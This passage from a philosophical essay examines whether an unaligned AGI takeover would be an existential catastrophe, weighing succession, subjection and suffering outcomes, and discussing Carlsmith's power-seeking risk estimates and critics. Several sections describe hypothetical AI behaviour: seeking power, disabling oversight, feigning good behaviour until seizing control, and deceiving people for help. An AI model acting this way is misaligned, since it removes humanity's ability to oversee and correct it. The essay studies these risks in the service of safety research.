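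Finneron-Burns reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *‘Humanity’*. She starts with cases where people survive but humanity seems to be over. In one, a disaster leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. Their survival, even if happy, would hardly reassure people who worry about existential risk. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so losing any of these ends it. On this view, replacement by AI would end humanity even if the machines thought, felt and created as well as we do.

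Finneron-Burns uses a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies should matter. From the point of view of the universe, it may not matter which species writes symphonies, but it matters to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. This explains why many people would object to a world of machines, even a perfectly pleasant one. The requirement of flourishing is harder to accept, because it implies that humanity would already be extinct under a global tyranny, even though people were still alive, and would return from extinction if they overthrew the tyrant.

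### The verdicts

The table applies four definitions to the five outcomes. "Loss of potential" combines Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, "loss of expected value" is the test Greaves proposes, and the last column uses the account of humanity Finneron-Burns defends. None of these writers assesses all five outcomes, so the verdicts are inferences from what they say.

| Outcome | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Loss of potential | Loss of expected value | End of humanity |
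| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barren world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Succession | Yes | Disputed | Only if the successors' future is worth much less than ours | Yes |
| Subjection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comfort | No | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not |
| Mass suffering | Only if humans also die out | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, if it lasts | Only if humans die out or live wretchedly |

A barren world qualifies under every definition in the table, so anyone who thinks unaligned AGI might produce one can call it an existential risk without choosing a definition. Subjection qualifies under every definition except the one in the first column, which considers only survival.

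Bostrom and Ord might disagree about whether succession destroys potential. Suppose the machines that replace us enjoy themselves enormously but have no interest in right and wrong. They are intelligent life from Earth, and Bostrom could regard their happiness as a desirable development. But they aren't moral agents, so for Ord they aren't part of humanity, and humanity's potential ended when the last human died. Ord could still argue that humanity's potential includes the good it does for other beings, and that these machines exist because of us. However, people didn't choose to create this happiness, and they can no longer add to it.

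Convergence Analysis accepts a related oddity in Ord's definition. The loss of humanity's potential could in theory be not very bad, or not bad at all, because aliens or other moral agents unrelated to us might make good use of the part of the universe that humans would have settled. Counting potential for value anywhere in the universe would avoid this oddity but bring back the problem of the happy aliens.

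### Whether AI successors would have value

The succession outcome is defined as one in which the successors' lives are valuable. This doesn't show that a real unaligned AI would lead to such lives, and much of the literature on replacing humans is about carefully designed AI.

Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, they should let humanity die out and give its resources to the creatures. He assumes that artificial minds could have every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that designers could fairly easily leave out human defects such as aging and cruelty.

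Many people accept that it would be wrong to benefit ourselves a little by harming future generations far more, for example by making global warming worse. They accept this even though our choices affect which people are born, so the victims would otherwise never have existed. Shiller thinks it is hard to accept this principle while rejecting its counterpart, that we should greatly benefit future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice. He argues that creating artificial creatures instead of more humans would be such a benefit, because they would have better lives and might need less land, energy and food.

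Shiller considers three objections to his proposal. The first is that struggle and imperfection might make lives better. He replies that designers could then include the right amount, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had it. The second is that people could use medicine to improve themselves, but he expects that starting from scratch would be easier. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that a token number of people could go on living in small communities if the species has value in itself. With that concession, his proposal becomes something like the comfort outcome.

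Even if he is right about all of this, his argument doesn't justify a takeover. He explicitly rules out forcing replacement on people against their wishes, and suggests that each generation could be smaller than the last. More importantly, his successors have good lives because somebody chose their traits, and nobody can count on an unaligned AI to have the traits its designers wanted. His argument therefore gives people a reason to keep control until they know how to create such beings, rather than let the first unaligned AGI inherit the world.

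Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* has the same gap. It argues that building beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. An AI human-like enough to play this role is again a rather special kind of AI.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that AIs which don't share human preferences might be about as valuable as AIs which do. It starts from total utilitarianism, including a version that counts satisfied preferences instead of wellbeing, which gives no special weight to human preferences. If AIs matter morally and get what they want, it makes no difference in itself whether people would have wanted the same things. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI that did so would probably build a civilisation of its own.

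*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that unaligned AIs could be conscious. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it probably isn't a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than what the mind is made of, so sophisticated AIs could have it whether or not they were aligned.

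This is some evidence that consciousness doesn't need a human brain. It is much weaker evidence about computers, because octopuses and humans are both animals with nerve cells and bodies to keep alive. Shiller simply assumes that artificial consciousness is possible, but calls it very reasonable to think that we could never know whether we had created it. Even a conscious AI might not have a good life, because it could be miserable or feel so little that its experiences hardly mattered.

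Another reply is that an unaligned AI's goals would be arbitrary. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people are too quick to compare AIs to children. He suggests it would be just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. The paper responds that human goals can look arbitrary too. Wanting a luxury watch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but getting the watch can still satisfy somebody. Developers also train AIs largely on human writing, so even an AI that doesn't share our preferences may pick up many of our ideas about what is valuable.

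The AI may also pick up the ideas without caring about them, as the essay concedes. The essay also points out that few humans are total utilitarians, and that most would rather use aligned AI to make themselves and their families rich than to fill the universe with happy minds. Some human preferences could also limit how many happy minds exist. Most people want to preserve nature, whereas an AI that cared less about it could build data centres on protected land and run huge numbers of conscious minds in them. The essay concludes that, for a total utilitarian, work on alignment could be either good or bad overall.

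A few people with unusual aims could greatly affect how much value the future contains. Suppose that humans with aligned AI devote only 1% of their resources to creating good lives on purpose, and that this produces 1,000 times as much value per unit of resources as creating value as a side effect. That 1% then produces about ten times as much value as the other 99%. The numbers are invented, but a large advantage for deliberate effort seems plausible. An unaligned civilisation would need altruists of its own to produce as much value. It might have them, but nobody has given a strong reason to expect it. Humans could also keep control and decide later to create AI successors, but they couldn't take control back after losing it.

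Uncertainty about successors can affect whether the takeover itself is an existential catastrophe. Suppose that humans will die, and that there is a probability *q* that the AI civilisation will be worth as much as humanity's future would have been. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The expected loss is then:

60 − (*q* × 60) = 60 × (1 − *q*)

If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than 90% of expected value, the takeover qualifies only if *q* is below 10%, whereas with a 50% threshold *q* only has to be below 50%. Someone who puts *q* at 25% expects a 75% loss, so whether they should call the death of every human an existential catastrophe depends on which threshold they use. Greaves mentions this kind of problem in a footnote. If reasonable people can hold different probabilities on the same evidence, an unaligned AI takeover may count as an existential catastrophe under some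 of those probabilities and not under others.

Even if succession by AI isn't an existential catastrophe, it would be an atrocity if it involved killing all eight billion people alive now. If humanity's future would otherwise contain eight trillion lives, those people are only 0.1% of the total, so their deaths barely affect a calculation of expected value. But a good future wouldn't make up for killing them, just as a murderer doesn't make up for his crime by raising a happy family in the victim's house. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* itself says that the main reason extinction from AI would be bad is that everyone alive would die.

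### Surviving without power

Subjection to AI resembles the nuclear and climate disasters that Greaves describes in that people survive. If billions of people live for millions of years in misery or at the edge of starvation, most of the future's potential value is lost. That makes the outcome an existential catastrophe unless the AI creates enough good lives elsewhere to make up for the loss. In that case, which could be called succession with human prisoners, someone adding up value might say that no existential catastrophe had occurred, though the prisoners could reasonably disagree.

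The most difficult case is a takeover that leaves people comfortable, because it may look like success to the people living in it. Nobody is hungry, diseases have cures, and people spend their time with friends or making music, but they can't leave their allotted part of the universe or overrule the AI. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the answers to three questions.

How much humanity loses in a takeover depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose people would otherwise have settled a billion star systems, and the AI leaves them one. If each system could support the same number of equally good lives, and value is the sum of those lives, humanity has lost 99.9999999% of it, which for practical purposes is as bad as extinction. But if having one flourishing civilisation accounts for 80% of the value humanity could achieve, the loss is at most 20%, well below either threshold.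 Shiller similarly suggests that if preserving the species has inherent value, a token number of humans is probably enough.

The AI might also do something valuable with the other 999,999,999 systems. If it fills them with beings who live as well as humans would have, total value hasn't fallen much, and the outcome does not qualify under Greaves's test or any other test based on total value. If it fills them with paperclips instead, the loss remains. So one outcome can qualify and another not, even though humans live in exactly the same way in both, because of what the AI does with the other systems.

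An AI takeover could leave people comfortable but never again able to decide anything important. They would have lost something even if nobody were less happy. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of values other than wellbeing could in principle be an existential catastrophe. This loss would qualify only if self-government makes up most of the value of humanity's future. Many people think self-government is important, but probably fewer would say that a long, happy and creative life under a benevolent AI has less than half the value of the same life without one.

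The difference is bigger if the AI might not stay benevolent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that it stops looking after people. The chance that they are still comfortable after 10,000 years is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Humans in control would also face dangers, but they could try to reduce them.

For Finneron-Burns, humanity would probably survive a takeover that left people in comfort, because they would still have human bodies and could reason, create and flourish. But she also gives an example in which people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and suggests that humanity would then be over. A comfortable outcome could therefore become the end of humanity by her definition, with no identifiable moment when it happened.

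### Suffering on a vast scale

An AI that didn't care about suffering might create enormous numbers of minds that feel pain, perhaps because pain made them better workers. It might also keep humans alive in terrible conditions. If this made the future worth −600, the loss would be 660, eleven times the loss if everyone died painlessly. This would be an existential catastrophe under any reasonable threshold, even if more humans were alive than ever.

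Permanence matters more here than in the other cases. The sadist in the earlier example does huge damage but leaves the later future intact. Greaves suggests making the difference precise by asking, at each later date, whether most of the value of the future *from that date onwards* is still missing. In the sadist's case, the answer is no after 2200. If an AI tortured people for a century and then gave humanity back its freedom, the answer would also become no, so the episode wouldn't be an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires permanence. Requiring permanence may keep the concept focused, but preventing such a century would clearly be no less important than preventing a painless extinction.

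Who suffers also matters. If humans live in comfort while the AI tortures other minds, humanity hasn't ended on Finneron-Burns's account, since human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing all remain. Ord's definition leads to a different answer because he says the value of humanity's actions depends partly on their effects on non-humans, so people who built the machine responsible for this suffering would have realised their potential very badly.

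### Population ethics

The size of the future matters more under the total view than under the others, because every good life that never happens counts as a loss. A barren world is therefore much worse than the deaths alone would suggest, and a future in which humans live comfortably is still a catastrophe if the rest of the universe stays empty. People who hold this view also have the least reason to mind who lives the good lives, so they may welcome AI successors.

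On person-affecting views, roughly, an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody. People who are never born don't miss anything, so the loss of future generations counts for little or nothing. A barren world is then terrible because eight billion people die, and good successors wouldn't make it any better for them. A comfortable life under AI control might be better for people than the present, since most have no prospect of controlling resources in space anyway. If humanity died out peacefully, as Shiller proposes, with each generation choosing to have fewer children, someone with a strict person-affecting view might find nothing wrong with it.

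These views also make existential catastrophes harder to distinguish from other disasters. If nearly all the value at stake belongs to people who are already alive, a plague that kills 60% of them destroys roughly 60% of that value, and could exceed the 50% threshold even if the population recovers within a century. Extinction still qualifies, but it differs from other disasters only in how many people it kills.

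The practical consequences differ too. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives the example of delaying a cure for aging by 100 years to reduce the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation, but the delay would let billions die of old age, so somebody who cares only about present people should refuse it. Somebody whose priority is preserving the human species might accept it, and so might a total utilitarian who expects humans to make much better use of the future than AI would. The essay rejects special concern for the human species as unfair discrimination against other minds, but people can reasonably be attached to their own kind and still think others matter.

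Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On these views, mass suffering is by far the worst of the five outcomes, and subjection may be worse than a barren world. A barren world can even be better than a succession in which a great many minds are happy and a smaller number are in agony. The deaths of everyone alive would still be a serious harm, but the empty universe afterwards might not be.

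Greaves suggests that people who need a benchmark other than extinction should choose one that fits their reasons for not using extinction. For example, if they think extinction would be good only because humans harm other animals, they could measure how much of the intrinsic value of human lives an event destroys and leave the animals out of the calculation. A barren world and subjection would then qualify again. This benchmark wouldn't help someone who thinks happiness can never make up for suffering, because on that view human lives have no positive value to lose.

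Some people don't think wellbeing matters most. Finneron-Burns quotes Derek Parfit's description of those who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and who think the greatest achievements are still to come. For them, a world left to an AI that made great discoveries without feeling anything might still have some value. They would also think that humans who lived comfortably but had stopped discovering anything had lost most of what mattered.

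## The theoretical argument that unaligned AGI could cause such an outcome

Whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe matters for a list only if unaligned AGI could plausibly cause one. No AI has ever taken over the world, so the case is mostly theoretical. Vold and Harris found that people rarely set the argument out step by step, so they reconstructed it from the work of Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. It has four premises:

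- Someone could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- People may be unable to control a system that has such an advantage over them.
- A system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so the uncontrollable system could have goals that conflict with human values.
- AI systems are likely to converge on certain subgoals that are bad for humans.

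The conclusion is that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity. An AI could pose this threat without being conscious or hating anyone. Vold and Harris quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who may have nothing against ants but is in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill.

### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". People couldn't, by definition, control a system with that advantage, but it is harder to show that anyone could build one. Vold and Harris use the term in a weaker sense, to mean roughly ability well above the human level in the domains that matter. Such a system would be easier to build, but people might be able to contain it, just as anyone can turn off a chess program that plays far better than any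 human.

The usual argument that humans would lose control to unaligned AGI compares humans with gorillas, whose future now depends more on humans than on gorillas, apparently because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the same argument about chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have a lot of influence over the AI they build.

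A more practical worry is that advanced systems are hard to predict. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made winning moves that neither its engineers nor human experts had foreseen. If a system that runs financial markets or makes military decisions acted just as unpredictably, people might not understand what was going wrong until it was too late to intervene.

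The traditional story of how an AI would get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a more intelligent successor, which could do the same, and so on. Bostrom thinks a much less capable "seed AI" could start the process if it could improve its own architecture.

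The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth this story depends on. Even if a machine can improve itself, its improvements may get smaller. Vold and Harris report a similar suggestion from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, that all forms of intelligence may face a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. The philosopher David Chalmers says an AI might also lack the resources for an upgrade, or find that the gains weren't worth the effort.

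Suppose a system's ability is 100 units, and its first redesign adds 10. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the system never gets past 120. If each redesign instead raises its ability by 10%, the system passes 11,000 after 50 redesigns. The system keeps improving either way, but its ability explodes only if the gains compound. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

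*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that growth could be rapid even without one machine redesigning itself. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power for the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Improvements made after the main training run may contribute another factor of three. If trends like these continue beyond the point where AI does as much thinking as all human researchers combined, the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

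This partly answers Thorstad, because enough researchers can overcome diminishing returns for a while. But the figures mostly measure research inputs rather than outputs. The paper itself predicts slower progress in fields such as drug development, where experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is.

The argument also works without an intelligence explosion. Vold and Harris note that an AI wouldn't need a drive to improve itself if people had commercial reasons to keep improving it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes a future in which millions of AIs, none of them more intelligent than a human, run large parts of the economy and the world's weapons. If Thorstad is right, the danger remains but is probably smaller, since people would have longer to notice and correct problems.

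### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. An AI could in principle excel at all of these and have no goal except making paperclips.

An AGI could also have a sensible goal that leaves something out. Russell imagines asking a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that works perfectly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

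Some critics find such examples absurd. Vold and Harris quote the writer Michael Chorost, who says that by the time an AI could imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it would know that doing so would be wrong. But the AI might know this and not care, just as a con artist may understand that fraud is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't lead it to try to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it learns what humans mean by "good".

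A more careful objection, from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, is that a single notion of intelligence may not support both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI could overpower us. The thesis is plausible if intelligence is only the skill of finding means to given ends. But people usually describe superintelligence as outperforming humans in virtually every domain, and that seems to include thinking about which ends are worth having. If the argument uses the broad sense to show that AI would be powerful and the narrow sense to show that it could have any goal, it is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

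The best reply is to use the narrow sense throughout. Hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons research would all help an AI take over, and none of them obviously requires the ability to question one's own goals. An AI might also question its goals and keep them. If it asks whether to go on making paperclips, it may well answer by working out how many paperclips each option would produce. The objection does show that defenders of the argument can't establish that a machine would be dangerous merely by calling it superintelligent. They have to explain why the narrow skills would be enough, and Carlsmith tries to do this by specifying which abilities he means.

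Another weakness of the orthogonality thesis is that it only concerns what is possible in principle. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that intelligence and good goals could still go together in practice. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and they don't want to build one that would kill them.

However, developers may still get the goals wrong. Vold and Harris describe an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner whose designers reward it for the amount of dirt it picks up. It learns to dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again. Cappelen and colleagues add that even goals that developers choose deliberately can cause conflict. A company will want AI workers that promote its own success, often at the expense of other people.

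How often AGI would turn out unaligned depends on how difficult alignment is. If an AGI is already unaligned, the orthogonality thesis is needed only to show that it could still be competent enough to be dangerous.

### Power as a means

The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to explain why an AI with strange goals wouldn't just leave people alone. It holds that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, so almost any intelligent system is likely to adopt them. Whether an AI's goal is to cure malaria or to make paperclips, it will do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if somebody switches it off. In Bostrom's example, a paperclip maximiser uses up the resources that people need to survive because those resources are also useful for making paperclips.

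Gallow, another philosopher, has challenged this reasoning. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that he has shown that some of the traditional arguments may fail in standard decision theory, at least if we know nothing about the AI's goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, answer that Gallow mostly considers single decisions, whereas an AI's dangerous behaviour would involve a series of them. This matters because someone who will make only one choice, between cash and a week by the sea, has no use for the cash unless they value it for its own sake. If they have more choices to make afterwards, the cash is useful for nearly all of them.

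Dropping the assumption of total ignorance also helps the argument. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AIs may live in hostile conditions, where people constantly delete them, replace them with better models and take the products of their work. An AI that wanted to survive would then be more likely to come into conflict with people. But they treat whether the AI will seek power, whether people will treat it badly and whether the result will be a catastrophe as separate questions. They claim only that these considerations lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points, which is much weaker than claiming that almost any intelligent system will try to take over.

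Another objection, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung attribute to the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power may be no more useful than moderate power. For example, an AI that wants to fill one warehouse with paperclips doesn't need to control a planet. They reply that developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which has no natural limit, unlike "have fun tonight". They also think that a sufficiently superior AGI could disempower humanity with little effort, so even a small benefit might be reason enough to do it.

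This reply is convincing for a system that is vastly superior to humans. An AGI that only matched humans would run a serious risk of losing, and might well prefer to cooperate. Instrumental convergence is therefore a stronger reason to worry about superintelligence than about AGI, unless the AGI can expect to become much more powerful by waiting.

Finally, an AGI might not pursue any consistent goal. Training could instead leave it with a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful for general tasks that an AGI will probably be able to plan, and therefore to recognize when power would help. Even without planning, it could learn to acquire resources, because training reinforces habits that work and acquiring resources often does. They cite experiments in which present AI systems tried to disable oversight, though it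 is unclear how accurately the systems' written reasoning reflects their internal processes.

### Whether possibility is enough

Even if every premise is true, Vold and Harris's version of the argument shows only that somebody could build a threatening system. Somebody could also build a bridge designed to collapse, but that isn't a good reason to fear bridges. An entry on the list needs a credible path to catastrophe, so we need some reason to think that people are likely to build dangerous systems.

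Vold and Harris call the risk "(very) low probability" and indirect, because none of the usual scenarios has an AI directly eliminating the whole population. Whether a scenario is direct matters less than they suggest, since Russell's oxygen-burning catalyst would kill everyone as a side effect. The premises also don't support calling the probability very low. They imply only that the outcome is possible, which is compatible with a probability of one in a billion or nine in ten.

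The argument is still useful because it describes a mechanism. By the standard Bostrom applied to the first atomic test, that is probably enough to call unaligned AGI an existential risk. But it doesn't show whether the risk is comparable to that of engineered pandemics or as negligible as that of an everyday act such as helping a stranger across the road.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith's argument is an attempt to fill this gap. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. An AGI would probably qualify if it could plan, but so might a system that was much less general. He then gives six premises, each with a probability that assumes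 the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
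| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5%. He puts the chance that alignment is so much harder at only 40% because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and because regulation and liability should discourage companies from deploying systems they don't trust. But some AIs may pretend to be better behaved than they are, and some companies may take the risk because their competitors do.

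AI systems could also do enormous damage without disempowering humanity. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, yet governments survived both disasters. After a serious AI accident, companies might recall products and countries might ban certain systems, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. But he notes that governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it.

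He admits that these numbers are rough guesses. When he entered low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying so many probabilities may also bias the answer downward. People are reluctant to say that anything is nearly certain, and six premises at 90% each give only 53%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what it would take for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what it would take to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this framing may lead readers to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith still got about 5% when he compressed the argument into three premises, but this is a weak check because he had already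 spent so long thinking about the longer version. He also describes his figure as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false.

Both 5% and 10% are overall probabilities. To estimate the conditional one, for AGI that somebody invents before solving alignment, we can take the first three premises as given and multiply only the last three:

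0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25

That is a one in four chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. This estimate is rough, because Carlsmith's third premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system and doesn't require that anyone has built an unaligned AGI. But the estimate shows that someone who thinks the overall risk is quite small can still think unaligned AGI would be extremely dangerous.

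Yudkowsky and Soares would put the figure far higher. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Carlsmith's last three premises would each need a probability of about 98% to produce a 95% chance of catastrophe.

It is hard to be so confident about a chain of events that nobody has observed. Cappelen and colleagues report an objection from a critic, Rory Svarc, who points out that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they rarely wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they can hurt each other, and humans might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. Their reply is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence would succeed if it attempted a takeover. It is a weaker reason to be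 nearly certain that a superintelligence would try, and an even weaker one for AGI that is no more capable than people.

### Disempowerment as a catastrophe

Carlsmith's last premise is that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. This premise classifies the outcome that the earlier premises predict, so the argument can't be independent evidence for the classification. He says he hasn't thought about this premise very much. He assigns it 95% because he judges that humans losing power by accident would very probably ruin most of the value of the future.

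He considers a few ways this could be wrong. Intelligent systems might converge on the same good goals, which he doubts, or the AIs that replaced us might be conscious and get what they wanted. He thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose this deliberately and not have it forced on them.

Suppose that someone is much more optimistic about AI successors, or thinks that people living comfortably under AI control would have kept most of what matters, and so puts the last premise at 50%:

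0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.027

The total falls from about 5% to 2.7%, and the figure that takes the first three premises as given falls from 25% to 13%. The chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 is 5.4% in both cases. So two people could agree about everything that will happen and still report risks that differ by a factor of nearly two.

Even 13% would be high for an existential risk. To make the risk negligible this way, one would have to be almost sure that losing power to AI wouldn't be a catastrophe. Few people who think about the possible outcomes are that sure, since those outcomes include everyone dying and nothing of value existing afterwards.

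### Whether AI could do without people

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the media sometimes cover criticism of existential risk from AI extensively, but academics have paid it much less attention. One of the more detailed popular critiques is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They object to the idea that a more intelligent species naturally drives less intelligent ones to extinction. Plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, and many of the species that died out were more intelligent than plants.

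The essay argues that when one species wipes out another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI can't currently do any of these. People supply AI with electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep the plants that produce our oxygen. AI can't physically hunt us, and we control its effect on the climate. To do without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Building these would take a long time and give humans many chances to step in, which the essay calls checkpoints.

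This is a good argument against sudden extinction caused by an AI that exists only in data centres, but it works less well against a patient AI. An AI that depends on people for 30 years has a reason to behave well for that long, and the dependence ends once people have automated everything. Carlsmith makes a similar point about deployed systems, which may have good strategic reasons to behave until seizing power is worth the risk.

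The checkpoints also work only if people use them. Each automated factory may be profitable for its owner, and a country that refuses to build them may fall behind. In the meantime, an AI could get human help by paying for it or by deceiving people. Richards and colleagues recognise that an AI might manipulate people, and propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies do against phishing. That might work against a scammer, but expecting it to work against a superintelligence seems optimistic.

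The Devonian example helps Richards and colleagues' case less than they think. The plants had no weapons, plan or hostility, yet they helped kill three-quarters of all species by changing the air. Russell's catalyst works in the same way. If causing extinctions doesn't require intelligence, we should worry about less intelligent AI as well, and Richards and colleagues do say that flawed AI in charge of nuclear weapons would be dangerous.

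The essay's argument is also limited to extinction. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep some of us alive, but not to let us make our own decisions. People depend on cows for milk and so keep them alive, but the cows don't control their own future. A world in which AI kept humans alive to maintain its power stations could be an existential catastrophe, even though every prediction in the essay would have come true.

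Richards and colleagues call extinction from AI "not an impossibility" and mainly argue that it shouldn't be a global priority. They compare the worry with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. That comparison only fits tiny probabilities, and 5% isn't tiny. They also call an asteroid strike a "known existential risk" while defending spending relatively little on preventing one. By the same reasoning, unaligned AGI could be an existential risk and still be a low priority.

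### What a sceptic has to believe

Cappelen and colleagues approach the problem from the opposite direction and ask how humanity might survive. They start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems that ran the government but left people free in their private lives wouldn't count. They then describe four ways in which the argument could fail:

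- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have no goal that would lead them to destroy us.
- Oversight: powerful AI systems may have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

A technical plateau would require little of us, but anyone who expects one has to explain why recent progress would stop in time. AI would also have to plateau below the level at which terrorists could use it to destroy humanity. One problem with a ban is that each country or company gains by continuing while others stop. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade people to support a ban, noting that the Hindenburg disaster ended airship development. But car accidents kill over a million people a year, and nobody has banned cars. A ban on AI might also have to last for thousands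 of years.

Alignment in this sense doesn't require AIs to be benevolent. They could be indifferent to humans and spend their time on obscure mathematics. But companies have no use for an indifferent AI. If one flew off into space without harming anybody, its developers would build another that did what they wanted. Oversight has a similar problem, because each success would encourage researchers to build more powerful systems, and the safeguards would have to keep working on those too.

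If AGI arrives before alignment is solved, the scenarios in which humanity avoids catastrophe become less plausible. Scientific barriers will have failed to prevent AGI, though they might still prevent much more powerful systems. Any ban would have to come after businesses and governments had started to rely on the technology. The systems could be harmless by luck. If they were not, researchers could still discover how to align them later, but oversight would have to prevent a catastrophe until then.

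A sceptic can rely on all four stories at once. Suppose each has a 50% chance of saving humanity if the others have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For that chance to fall below 1%, each story would need a probability of about 69%, or the sceptic could be 99% confident in one of them. Thorstad's doubts about growth make a technical plateau more likely, and Gallow's criticism does the same for alignment, but neither justifies confidence close to 99%.

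Asking how humanity could survive AI shifts the burden of proof, which is part of the approach's appeal to people who worry about AI. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI usually assume humanity will continue and ask what could destroy it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start from destruction and ask what could save us. Starting from destruction may bias the estimate of risk upwards, just as Carlsmith's list of premises may bias it downwards. Dung objects that Cappelen and colleagues could have missed some ways to survive, so their method gives only an upper limit on the risk.

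His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, some aligned and some not, in which the aligned ones protect us. In a simple model that Cappelen and colleagues describe, this is safer than having a single AI in charge. If any given AI has a 60% chance of being aligned (an invented figure), relying on one means a 40% chance of disaster. If many AIs bargain with each other instead, the aligned ones might get about 60% of the resources and humanity would survive. However, the AIs might fight rather than bargain, and the unaligned ones might find it easy to kill us even if outnumbered.

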